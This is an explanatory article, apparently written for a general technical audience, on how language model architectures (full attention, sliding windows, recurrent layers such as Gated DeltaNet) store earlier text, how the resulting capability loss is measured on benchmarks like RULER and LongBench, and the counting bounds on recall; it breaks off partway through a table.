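# What language models lose when their memory, context or recurrence is restricted

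## How language models hold earlier text in memory

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers that revise it in turn. From the last layer's output for a token, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the layers compute, to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, and lower is better. Researchers often compare models by their loss on text kept out of training.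 *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 40,000 samples of web text for this comparison.

Most of the arithmetic in a layer handles each token separately. Designs differ in the one component that moves information between tokens. Some keep a record of every earlier token, some keep only the latest few hundred or few thousand, and some compress all earlier text into a fixed-size summary. A model's state is whatever it carries forward from text it has already processed, and on long documents the size of the state in bytes accounts for a large part of the cost of running the model.

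### Full attention and the KV cache

The transformer, the dominant design for language models, moves information between tokens by attention. For each token the layer computes a key, a value and a query. The key works as a label, the value is the content stored under that label, and the query is matched against labels. The layer multiplies the current query with the key of every token so far, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and adds up the values with those weights:

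`o_t = sum over i ≤ t of softmax_i(q_t · k_i / √d) v_i`

Here d is the length of the key vector. A layer runs many such operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own keys and values. A layer uses full attention when the sum runs over all earlier tokens, so each token has direct access to every earlier one. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a single well-matched key can receive nearly all the weight. The output is then close to an exact copy of one earlier value, even if that value lies thirty thousand tokens back.

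The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. Recomputing them for each new token would take a prohibitive amount of computation, as *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains, so the model stores them in a KV cache that gains one entry per token. *SPHERICAL KV* (2026) calculates the cache's size in bytes by multiplying the number of texts processed at once by the number of layers, the number of tokens, the number of heads, the combined length of a key and a value, and the bytes per number. Grouped-query attention, a common way to save memory, reduces the number of heads in this calculation by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. The model can still read every token.

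### Sliding windows

Sliding-window attention uses the same formula as full attention but sums over only the most recent w tokens. Once the window is full, each new entry replaces the oldest, so the cache stops growing. The model can access text inside the window as exactly as under full attention. Older text has no entry in that layer, but some information about it can still arrive indirectly, because each token in the window attended to tokens up to w positions back in the layer below, and its vector carries some blend of their content.

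Window sizes vary widely between models. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B alternates layers that use 128-token windows with layers that use full attention. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) uses 4,096-token windows in three of every four layers and keeps full attention in the last layer. Both models keep full attention in some layers, and *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that converting every layer to windowed attention typically degrades quality seriously because some layers depend on distant text.

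### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer keeps no list of tokens. The modern form goes back to Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*. Under softmax, each weight depends on query and key jointly through an exponential, so the layer needs all the old keys whenever a new query comes. They replaced the exponential with a plain product of transformed queries and keys. The query then factors out of the sum, and what remains is a running total that the layer can update one token at a time. Without normalisation and the transformation of queries and keys, the update is

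`S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T`, with readout `o_t = S_t q_t`.

The term `v_t k_t^T` is a matrix with one row for each entry of the value and one column for each entry of the key. `S_t` is the sum of these matrices so far, and is the same size after a million tokens as after ten.

If all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying S_t by a key returns exactly the value stored with it, because every other term contributes zero. But if keys have 96 entries, at most 96 of them can be at right angles to each other. With more keys than that, some must overlap, and a readout can return the wanted value mixed with fractions of others. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, call these memory collisions. The plain sum also never removes anything, so outdated values stay in the matrix and add noise to later readouts.

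Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024) introduced in *Transformers are SSMs*, adds decay:

`S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T`

The layer computes α_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token and scales the whole matrix by it. Old content therefore fades, and a token that marks a change of subject can make it fade quickly. If α_t stayed at 0.99, an item would keep 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. The layer cannot fade one stale item without fading everything else by the same proportion.

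The delta rule makes the correction specific. In DeltaNet, the layer first reads out what the matrix currently holds under the new key, `S_(t-1) k_t`. It compares that with the new value and writes only the difference, scaled by a strength β_t between 0 and 1. With β_t at 1 and a key of length one, a later readout under that key returns the new value alone, and content under keys at right angles to it stays untouched. This amounts to overwriting where the plain update piles up. Gated DeltaNet combines the two ideas:

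`S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T`

where I is the identity matrix. Setting α_t near 0 clears the memory, and setting it near 1 leaves the pure delta rule.

Yang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models in the same way and tested whether each could retrieve one item hidden in a longer text. When the surrounding text was repetitive synthetic filler, the models had little else to store, so scores depended mainly on how well they retained the item. At 8K tokens, DeltaNet, which has no decay, found the item 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. Real essays filled up the memory and changed the ranking. At 4K tokens of essay text, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, Mamba-2 56.2% and DeltaNet 18.6%. At 8K tokens, even Gated DeltaNet scored only 29.6%. The update rule therefore greatly affects how well a model with fixed-size memory retrieves earlier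 text, but none of these rules removed the limit.

Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, uses a separate decay number for each slice of the matrix instead of one per head. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with it in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points.

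### What each layer costs in memory

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of a single layer's state for one text of 32,768 tokens, with each number stored in 16 bits. The Olmo Hybrid model is a variant of Olmo 3 that replaces the sliding windows with Gated DeltaNet.

| Layer | What it stores | Memory per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention, multi-head | Keys and values of 32,768 tokens, 32 heads | 512 MiB |
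| Full attention, grouped-query | Keys and values of 32,768 tokens, 8 heads | 128 MiB |
| Sliding window, grouped-query | Keys and values of 4,096 tokens, 8 heads | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet | One matrix for each of 30 heads | 1.05 MiB |

In the multi-head layer, keys and values each have 128 entries, so the layer stores 2 × 32,768 × 32 × 128 = 268,435,456 numbers. At two bytes each, they take 536,870,912 bytes, or 512 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). Gated DeltaNet has keys of 96 entries and values of 192, so its 30 matrices hold 30 × 96 × 192 = 552,960 numbers, which take 1,105,920 bytes, or 1.05 MiB, regardless of the number of tokens. At 64K tokens, the sizes in the two full-attention rows would double and those in the other two would not change.

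The grouped-query layer's cache uses 4,096 bytes per token, so the whole Gated DeltaNet state takes as much memory as an exact cache of 270 tokens, about a page of text.

Few developers replace all attention with recurrence. Several large models released in 2026 are hybrids, which mix full-attention layers with recurrent or sliding-window layers. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by engineers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, lists Qwen3.5-397B with three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer, Ring-2.5-1T with seven, and MiMo-V2-Flash with five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer. The remaining full-attention layers account for most of the memory a hybrid uses to hold earlier text. Four grouped-query layers from the table need 512 MiB together. Replacing three of them with Gated DeltaNet layers reduces the total to about 131 MiB, while replacing them with 4,096-token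 sliding-window layers reduces it to 176 MiB. Each sliding-window layer holds about fifteen times as much state as a Gated DeltaNet layer, but the total with Gated DeltaNet is only about a quarter smaller.

### Three restrictions that differ

Discussions of "limited memory" in language models conflate three things that can vary separately: how much the model stores, how far back it can look, and how much hidden computation it carries forward.

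A recurrent layer stores less but has no cut-off distance, so a fact from 30,000 tokens ago may still be in the matrix if decay and collisions have not erased it. A sliding window keeps a perfect record up to a fixed distance and nothing beyond it. The window in the table takes about fifteen times the memory of Gated DeltaNet, yet it has no entry for a token 5,000 places back. Some forms of sparse attention keep the full cache but read only part of it for each new token, which saves arithmetic but barely reduces memory use. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) treats both the KV cache and the recurrent matrix as a state that each token updates and a query reads. It then formally defines the size of the state, the computation per token and the number of recallable facts as independent properties.

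In a transformer, the keys and values in layer 20 are computed from the output of layer 19, and layer 20 uses them when processing later tokens. Information therefore moves up the layers or forward in the text, but never down to a lower layer. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only after the model has written it out as a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this fact to define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of sequential computation that does not pass through an interpretable step such as written text. For a transformer with L layers, T tokens and vectors of D entries, the paper's upper bound on this depth grows as L(log T + log D). For a network with recurrent layers, it grows as (L + T) log D, because each token can add a step to the chain.

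A recurrent layer with 1 MiB of memory may thus allow a longer chain of hidden computation than a full-attention layer with 512 MiB. This is only a possibility, because the bound covers recurrence in general. The updates of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are linear in the state, which lets developers process many tokens in parallel during training, and their true sequential depth can be well below that bound. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), designs with latent recurrence, which feed hidden activations back into the model without turning them into text, could greatly increase the depth.

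### Why developers accept them, and what they may lose

Models' memory is restricted to reduce computation, speed up generation and handle longer texts. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of 32K tokens needs about 537 million comparisons per head, and doubling the length quadruples that number. In a recurrent or windowed layer, computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. During generation, speed is often limited by the movement of data between memory and processor, because the model must read the whole cache again for each new token. According to *SPHERICAL KV*, this problem usually starts at a few thousand tokens.

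*Prefill-as-a-Service* measured how fast a server produces cache while reading a prompt, which matters when the cache must be sent to a second machine that writes the answer. At 32K tokens, MiniMax-M2.5, which uses full attention throughout, produced 59.93 gigabits per second, and the hybrid MiMo-V2-Flash produced 4.66. The models also differ in size, so the mix of layers may not explain all of the thirteenfold gap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, compared a hybrid with a full-attention model trained by the same recipe. They report that the hybrid used up to 75% less KV cache, the most a model can save with full attention in one layer out of four, and generated text up to six times as fast at a context of one million tokens.

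These savings can come with a capability loss, which is how much worse a restricted model performs than an otherwise comparable unrestricted one. If the unrestricted model scores 80 on a test and the restricted one 74, the loss on that test is 6 points. The loss is negative if the restricted model scores higher. Zhang and colleagues claim that Kimi Linear beat its full-attention counterpart on every task they evaluated, though they were evaluating their own design.

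The loss in capability also depends on the task, even for the same two models. Yang and colleagues trained a transformer and a Gated DeltaNet model, both with 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. On six tasks that require finding information in a supplied text, Gated DeltaNet averaged 6.4 points lower than the transformer (30.6 against 37.0). On eight tests with short inputs, most of them common-sense questions, it averaged about 3 points higher (55.32 against 52.25).

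## How the cost of a memory restriction is measured

Yang and colleagues trained their two models the same way, so the 6.4-point gap in finding information probably comes from the restriction. In many published comparisons, the effect of the restriction is harder to isolate. Researchers differ in when they restrict the model, what they hold equal and which tests they run, and each choice can change the capability loss they find. "Capability cost" is a clearer name for this quantity, since "loss" also means the number that training minimises.

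### When the restriction comes in

In a matched comparison, researchers train two models from scratch that are alike except for the restriction. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, compares two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (here 5 billion of 28 billion). Each was trained on 1 trillion tokens. One used full attention in every layer, while the other replaced it in seven of every eight layers with Lightning Attention, a fast implementation of linear attention. A model trained under a restriction can adapt to it, for instance by using its remaining full-attention layers for long-range retrieval. The performance gap that remains is therefore the best estimate of the restriction's own effect. But every variant needs its own training run, which keeps most of these studies small. The largest models that Qiao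 and colleagues trained had 0.66 billion parameters and were trained on about 100 billion tokens.

A developer that already has a full-attention model can instead replace some of its layers with restricted ones and continue training. This measures what an existing model would lose, but it doesn't separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of whatever the model fails to relearn. Sun reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that when MiniMax tried to convert a model to sliding windows, continued training could hardly change attention patterns that had formed early. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the attempts ran for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, so too little retraining is probably not the explanation. A bad result after conversion is therefore weak evidence about a model trained with the restriction from the start.

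The design that needs the least compute restricts a model only after it has been trained. Qiao and colleagues took trained hybrid models and limited some of their layers to roughly the latest 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made predictions that depend on distant text much worse, while limiting the recurrent or sliding-window layers barely changed them. This kind of experiment shows which layers a particular model relies on for distant information. It can overestimate the harm a restriction does, because the model had no chance to adapt. It can also underestimate the harm, because a component may matter during training but be dispensable afterwards. In the same study, the type of recurrent or sliding-window layer affected how fast the full-attention layers learned to retrieve.

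### What the two models have in common

Two models with different sequence layers cannot match in every respect. If they have equal parameters and see equal numbers of tokens, they usually differ in computation. *MiniMax-01* estimates the training computation for b texts of n tokens each, in a model with l layers, vectors of d entries and h heads, as

`full attention: 72 b n l d² (1 + n/6d + 5/18d)`

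`hybrid: 72 b n l d² (1 + n/48d + 7/16h + 5/18d)`

The term n/6d accounts for the comparisons between tokens. The hybrid keeps full attention in one layer out of eight, so this term shrinks to an eighth. With d = 2,048, h = 16 and texts of 8,192 tokens, the bracket comes to 1.67 for the full-attention model and 1.11 for the hybrid, so the hybrid can train on 50% more tokens with the same computation. With texts of 1,024 tokens, it can train on only about 4% more.

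The matching rule can determine whether a hybrid performs about as well as full attention or better. At equal parameters and tokens, Qiao and colleagues found that the average loss of their hybrids closely tracked that of full attention. *MiniMax-01* compared models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters at equal computation and found that the hybrid had a lower loss. In its fitted curves, the loss at one unit of computation is 3.71 for full attention and 3.48 for the hybrid, and at 100 units it is 2.57 and 2.45. The two studies used different hybrids and different data, so the matching rule may not explain the whole difference between their results, but the formulas predict the direction of that difference.

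MiniMax also compared Lightning Attention with sliding windows at matched training speed, so it left out windows above 1,024 tokens, which trained more slowly. Among hybrids of 3 billion parameters, the one with Lightning Attention scored 98.0 on a needle test, in which the model has to find one planted sentence in a long text. Windows of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens scored 40.9, 57.9 and 41.6. These scores don't consistently rise or fall with window length, which suggests that single training runs vary a good deal. The comparison also excluded the 4,096-token window that Olmo 3 uses, so it provides little evidence about windows of that length.

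A stricter rule would give each window the same memory as a Lightning Attention layer, which stores d²/h numbers. A window of w tokens stores 2wd numbers if every head has its own keys and values, so the two use equal memory when w = d/(2h). With the values above, w is 64 tokens.

Comparisons of memory size also depend on what counts as memory. If the KV cache is included, full attention at 8,192 tokens holds 128 times as many numbers as a Lightning Attention layer in the same example. *MiniMax-01* argues that Lightning Attention has the larger capacity, because softmax attention can be computed by a recurrence whose running result has only about d entries. But that recurrence starts again from the first token for every new query, so it needs all the stored keys and values.

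### Points of score and extra tokens

Researchers usually measure loss of capability in points on a test. Points are easy to read but hard to compare across tests, and small gaps are often noise. On 500 right-or-wrong questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points if the models answer different questions, and usually less if they answer the same ones.

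A cost in training tokens is closer to what a developer pays. Qiao and colleagues fitted, for each architecture separately, the curve

`L(N, D) = a N^(−α) + b D^(−β)`

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To convert a gap, one takes the loss that the full-attention model reaches with D tokens and solves the restricted model's curve for the number of tokens that gives the same loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that the two curves differ only in b, which is 5% higher for the restricted model, and that β is 0.3. The restricted model then needs 1.05^(1/0.3) = 1.18 times as many tokens. If β is 0.1, it needs 1.63 times as many. A hybrid that processes 50% more tokens for the same computation would come out ahead with the 18% surcharge and behind with the 63% one.

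Some gaps can't be converted into a number of extra training tokens. More data shrinks only the second term, so if the restricted model's first term already exceeds the target loss, no amount of training closes the gap. The conversion also needs a measure that improves smoothly, so Qiao and colleagues chose loss-based measures for their curves instead of benchmark scores, which move in jumps.

### Why average loss hides recall failures

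Average loss takes little compute to measure, changes smoothly, and needs no questions or answer keys. It also predicts performance well on short texts, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a much weaker link between loss and performance on long ones.

An item from LongEval, a retrieval test, shows why a memory failure can barely change average loss. The text lists many lines, each with a name and a number. At the end, the model completes a sentence that gives the number in the line called "tender-clause", which is 45129. Most of that sentence repeats the question, so a model that has not retained the list can still predict those tokens easily. Only the number requires memory. If each digit is one token, a model that has to guess assigns each a probability of 1/10, which adds 5 × ln 10 = 11.5 to the summed loss. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, this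 adds 0.00115. In the AliceAI experiments, switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention changed average loss by about 0.02, about 17 times as much.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested this explanation on two models with prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of average loss. Perplexity on the answer tokens tracked LongEval accuracy closely, but perplexity on all other tokens had almost no relation to it. They also found that fewer than 10% of the tokens in a collection of US government reports depended strongly on distant text.

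Distant text still matters to the other 90%. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the available context at lengths from 2,000 tokens upwards, and in almost all settings more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict. The two findings are compatible if many tokens gain a little, perhaps from more evidence of topic and style, while a few gain a lot. Average loss reflects the many small gains. A fixed-size summary can plausibly provide many of these too, which would explain why a restricted model can match an unrestricted model's loss and still fail at recall.

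The median loss is a worse measure of recall than the mean. If fewer than 10% of tokens need distant text, a model can fail on all of them and its median may hardly change. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) proposes the median as a better guide to language quality, because a small number of very badly predicted tokens can dominate the mean.

### LongPPL

Fang and colleagues' remedy, LongPPL, is perplexity on the tokens that need distant context. A separate evaluator model selects them. For each token x_i it computes the long-short difference,

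`LSD(x_i) = log P(x_i | all earlier text) − log P(x_i | last K tokens)`

with K at 64, for example. In the LongEval sentence, suppose the evaluator gives a digit of 45129 a probability of 0.95 with the whole list in view and 0.10 with only the last 64 tokens. The difference is 2.25, so the digit counts as a key token. The word "line" gets about the same probability either way and drops out. A second threshold removes tokens that the evaluator predicts badly even with the full text. The two thresholds together separated answer tokens from other tokens in LongEval with 98.2% accuracy. The model under test then receives a score on the key tokens alone.

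Across a range of models, LongPPL on the government reports had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on the benchmark LongBench, while plain perplexity had no correlation with those scores. The LongPPL correlation is negative because lower perplexity is better.

The selection depends on the evaluator and on K. With K at 64, a token that needs a word from 100 places back counts as a key token, although even a 128-token window covers that distance. LongPPL measures prediction on text that someone else wrote, so it cannot show whether a model would use a remembered fact correctly in its own answer. It is noisy early in training, so Qiao and colleagues excluded their smallest model at its lowest token budget from the fit. It also has no advantage on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares ways of writing out reasoning, reports rank correlations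 of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for plain perplexity.

### RULER

Benchmarks test a model's answers directly. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) generate all the texts by program, so they can set the length and difficulty of each item. The 13 tasks are variants of eight types, and each has 500 items at every length tested, from 4K to 128K tokens.

| Subtask | What the text contains | Correct answer |
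| --- | --- | --- |
| Single needle | Essays, and one sentence that gives the "magic number" for "long-context" as 12345 | 12345 |
| Multi-key needle | The same, plus a sentence that gives 54321 for "large-model" as a distraction | 12345 |
| Multi-value needle | Two different numbers for "long-context" | Both numbers |
| Multi-query needle | One number for each of two names, with a question about both | Both numbers |
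| Variable tracking | X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, scattered through noise with a second chain | X1, X2, X3 |
| Common words | A long word list in which ten words are more common than the rest | The ten words |
| Frequent words | Coded text in which some words occur far more often than others | The top three |
| Question answering | Many short passages, one or more of which hold the answer | The answer |

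The subtasks require very different amounts of memory. To find a single needle in repetitive filler, the model has to store only one association. DeltaNet's scores showed that the same needle is much harder to retain when the filler is real essays. In the hardest multi-key version, the filler consists entirely of other needles, and the model has to store them all because the question comes last. An average over 13 tasks can hide a sharp drop in the score on that version.

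RULER scores an output only on whether it contains the right string. The benchmark's texts are artificial, and success on them may not carry over to real documents. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 models and found that needle-style tests did not reliably predict results on practical tasks.

### HELMET, LongBench and MTOB

HELMET covers seven kinds of task at up to 128K tokens, including summarisation, answering questions about long documents and writing answers with citations. In one task, the prompt contains many messages from bank customers, each with a number that stands for one of 77 kinds of request. The model must give the number for a new message. Since the numbers replace meaningful labels such as "lost card", the model has to learn what each number means from the examples.

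For summaries and some long-document questions, Yen and colleagues use GPT-4o as a judge, because the common alternative, ROUGE, counts overlapping words and barely changes with quality. When the newer GPT-4o version they tested was given 128K tokens of a novel instead of 8K, its summary score rose from 13.6 to 32.9 with the judge, but only from 15.9 to 17.0 with ROUGE. The judge can also make mistakes, however. Scores in the seven categories correlate weakly with each other, so a single HELMET average gives little information about what a restricted model has lost. None of the categories focuses on tracking a situation through a sequence of changes, where recurrence might help.

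*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) contains 21 datasets in English and Chinese. In one of them, the model has to count the distinct passages in a shuffled set of Wikipedia passages, some of which are repeated. The task requires the whole text, but GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored only 4.5% on it. When an unrestricted model scores near zero, restricting its memory can hardly lower the score further.

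Other LongBench tasks depend too little on the supplied text. Bai and colleagues tested models on questions from HotpotQA, a dataset built on Wikipedia, without supplying the documents. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k still scored 31.7, compared with 51.6 with the documents. Llama2-7B-chat-4k scored 25.5 without them and 25.4 with them. A memory restriction might therefore not lower Llama2's score, because the model made no measurable use of the text. The English texts also average only 6,711 words, much of which fits in a 4,096-token window, and many of the scores are based on word overlap. *LongBench Pro* (2026) addresses the short length with 1,500 natural items of 8K to 256K tokens.

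In MTOB (Machine Translation from One Book), the model translates sentences between English and Kalamang, a language with virtually no presence on the web, so it can hardly rely on prior knowledge. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the material consists of a grammar book, a word list and 375 translated sentence pairs, and researchers use extracts of about 50,000 or 100,000 tokens. Each test item is one new sentence, and the model has to find its words in the list and the relevant rules in the grammar. *SIEVE* (2026) advises against reprinting test sentences because they could leak into training data. The task is very hard for a model with a fixed-size state, which reads thousands of word pairs before it learns which ones it needs. The score does not distinguish a forgotten word from a misapplied rule, and one language is a narrow basis for general conclusions.

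### The MiniMax-Text-01 case

MiniMax relied on benchmarks when it chose the design of MiniMax-Text-01, a hybrid with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active for each token. In its experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, Lightning Attention alone did about as well as full attention on most tests but failed at needle retrieval. With full attention in every eighth layer, the hybrid matched or beat the full-attention model there too. The larger pair, with 28 billion parameters each, then produced these scores:

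| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBH (hard tasks of many kinds) | 28.2 | 32.2 |
| DROP (reasoning over paragraphs) | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| CMMLU (the same in Chinese) | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 65.6 | 67.5 |

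The hybrid scored higher than the other model on six of the eight tests, so there was no measured loss of capability on most of them. However, most of these tests have short inputs, and both models solved so few MATH problems that a weakness in long chains of reasoning would hardly show in the scores.

MiniMax's later model M2 uses full attention in every layer. In an explanation published by MiniMax (2025), Sun, who led M2's pretraining, recalls that the hybrid had looked just as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench. At larger scale, he writes, it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to combine several facts or steps. A model may retrieve any single fact and still fail at these tasks, because one missing fact or step can make the answer wrong. If a task has four steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently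 of the others, it gets all four right about 81% of the time.

The company then built proxy metrics, which are tests that need less compute and are meant to predict this weakness, and revised the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun does not know whether the proxies still predict real performance at an even larger scale, or whether other weaknesses remain hidden, and says the company had not run those experiments. Repeatedly revising a design against one metric also makes that metric less informative, because the design may improve on the metric without improving in real performance. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* calls the link between proxies and real performance "fragile".

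Sun gives more reasons to be cautious about such comparisons. Harder tasks need far more computation to distinguish a difference from noise, and a change in the training data can reverse the previous month's result. He also notes that linear attention is much more sensitive to numerical precision than full attention, and that MiniMax had serious precision problems while training M1, a later model with Lightning Attention. Rounding errors may therefore have contributed to the deficits, though Sun does not make that connection.

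Neither Sun's account nor *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives scores for the multi-hop deficit, names the tests that exposed it or identifies the full-attention model used for comparison. The size of the deficit is therefore unknown outside the company.

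## Recalling facts from a fixed-size state

Recall is easier to analyse than multi-hop reasoning because the size of a recurrent model's state limits how many facts the model can repeat. This limit holds for any update rule and any amount of training.

### The counting bound

A state of b bits can take at most 2^b different values. Suppose a recurrent model reads a list of n names, each followed by a value picked at random from V possibilities, and then has to answer a question about any one of them. There are V^n possible lists of values. If two different lists left the model in the same state, it would give the same answers for both, and at least one answer would be wrong for one of the lists. To get every answer right, the model needs a separate state for each list:

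`2^b ≥ V^n, so b ≥ n log2 V and n ≤ b / log2 V`

A ten-digit number has 10^10 possibilities, so storing one takes 10 × log2 10 = 33.2 bits. The 1.05 MiB state of one Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid holds about 8.85 million bits, enough for at most about 266,000 ten-digit numbers. A full-attention layer has no such fixed limit because its cache grows with each token. Even with grouped queries, each new token adds nearly a thousand times as many bits as a ten-digit number needs.

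The calculation counts only the values, which would be enough if the names and their order were fixed in advance. When the names first appear in the text, the model usually has to store something about them too, to tell them apart. It also needs part of its state for the topic, the grammar of the current sentence and everything else that helps predict the next token.

Memory collisions reduce capacity further. Each of the Gated DeltaNet layer's 30 heads can keep at most 96 pairs fully separate, which limits the layer to 2,880 such pairs, about 1% of the 266,000 ceiling. A model can tolerate some noise from collisions beyond that number, since it only has to tell ten digits apart, but a layer of this design is unlikely to come close to the ceiling.

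Finally, the model has to learn during training how to pack the facts into the state. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each have room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but warn that a model may still not learn to use that room. The bound can therefore show that a task is impossible for a given state, but not that a model will manage a task that fits.

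### Copying

Jelassi and colleagues apply the same counting argument to copying. A model reads a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D and must then reproduce it. After the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state, so each state leads to one output. A model with |S| possible states can therefore copy at most |S| of the D^L possible strings, and its chance of copying a random one correctly is at most |S| / D^L. Each bit missing from the state halves this limit, so a model whose state is ten bits too small has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of success.

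They prove that a two-layer transformer can copy a string with a width that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. The transformer in the proof takes the last n tokens it has written, finds where the same n tokens occur in the original, and writes the token that follows them. This method can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the original. For a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of size D, the probability of such a repeat is below L² / D^n, or 0.8% for 300 letters from an alphabet of 26 with n = 5. The result is consistent with the counting bound because the transformer's cache grows with the string.

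To see whether models learn this in practice, the team trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters from scratch on random strings of letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples to learn to copy as the best recurrent model did. In a second experiment, the team trained all models on strings of at most 50 tokens until they copied those perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The best transformer remained nearly perfect at 1,000 tokens, though it used a position encoding that the team had designed for its copying proof. Transformers with rotary position encoding, which is common in language models, did much worse on long strings than those with other encodings.

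The trained transformers also seem to use the method from the proof. When the researchers planted a repeated run of tokens in the string, accuracy hardly changed for runs of up to four tokens but dropped for runs of five or more, as expected if the model looks up the last five tokens.

A random string of 300 letters carries about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits, a tiny part of the state of a model this size. Mamba failed well below the limit set by the counting bound, so its difficulties here must come from how it stores information or how it learns.

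Two further tests show when a small state is enough. The model gets a string and a short run of tokens from it, and has to write what followed that run. When the run comes after the string, the model must already have stored the whole string, and the recurrent models did badly on strings longer than the 30 tokens they had trained on. When the run comes first, the model can store just the run, look for a match in the string and ignore the rest. In that order the recurrent models generalised perfectly to longer strings and beat two of the transformer variants.

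### The phone book

Jelassi and colleagues then tested two existing families of language models, Pythia transformers and Mamba, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and used the same tokenizer. Mamba generally had a slightly lower loss for its size, so weaker language modeling overall can't explain the results below. The models come from different developers, though, so the comparison is less strict than a matched training run.

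In the copying test, the prompt contained two copies of a passage of web text and the first word of a third. Even the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, did far better than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words made the task harder for both, but Mamba's accuracy fell more, and at 300 tokens even the largest Mamba copied no shuffled passage correctly. Ordinary prose follows patterns that let a model store it in fewer bits. Shuffling removes many of those patterns, so a small state fills up sooner.

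The phone-book test is closer to real use. The prompt lists randomly generated names and numbers, in lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", then gives two worked examples and a question about one of the names. With 70 or more entries, the 410-million-parameter transformer was more accurate than the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. The numbers in a 70-entry book contain only about 2,325 bits, or 291 bytes, which is again far below the limit set by the counting bound. Researchers have since run the test on models with 8 billion parameters.

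The gap is smaller on natural questions. On SQuAD, where a supplied paragraph contains the answer to each question, the two 2.8-billion-parameter models scored about the same on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as paragraphs got longer. The team had only 50 questions for each length, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

### How much recall matters in ordinary text

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much recall contributes to the loss on ordinary text. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile. Apart from the transformers, most were gated convolutions, a family of designs popular at the time. A convolution adds up earlier tokens with weights that depend on their distance, and a gate multiplies the result by a transformed version of the input.

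To find tokens that call for recall, the team looked for pairs of neighbouring tokens that had already occurred in the same text. After "Tim Rice" has appeared once, a second "Tim" makes "Rice" easy to predict for a model that remembers. The team left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model can know those by heart. The second tokens of the remaining pairs made up 6.4% of the text. For models of about 360 million parameters, perplexity was as follows:

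| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
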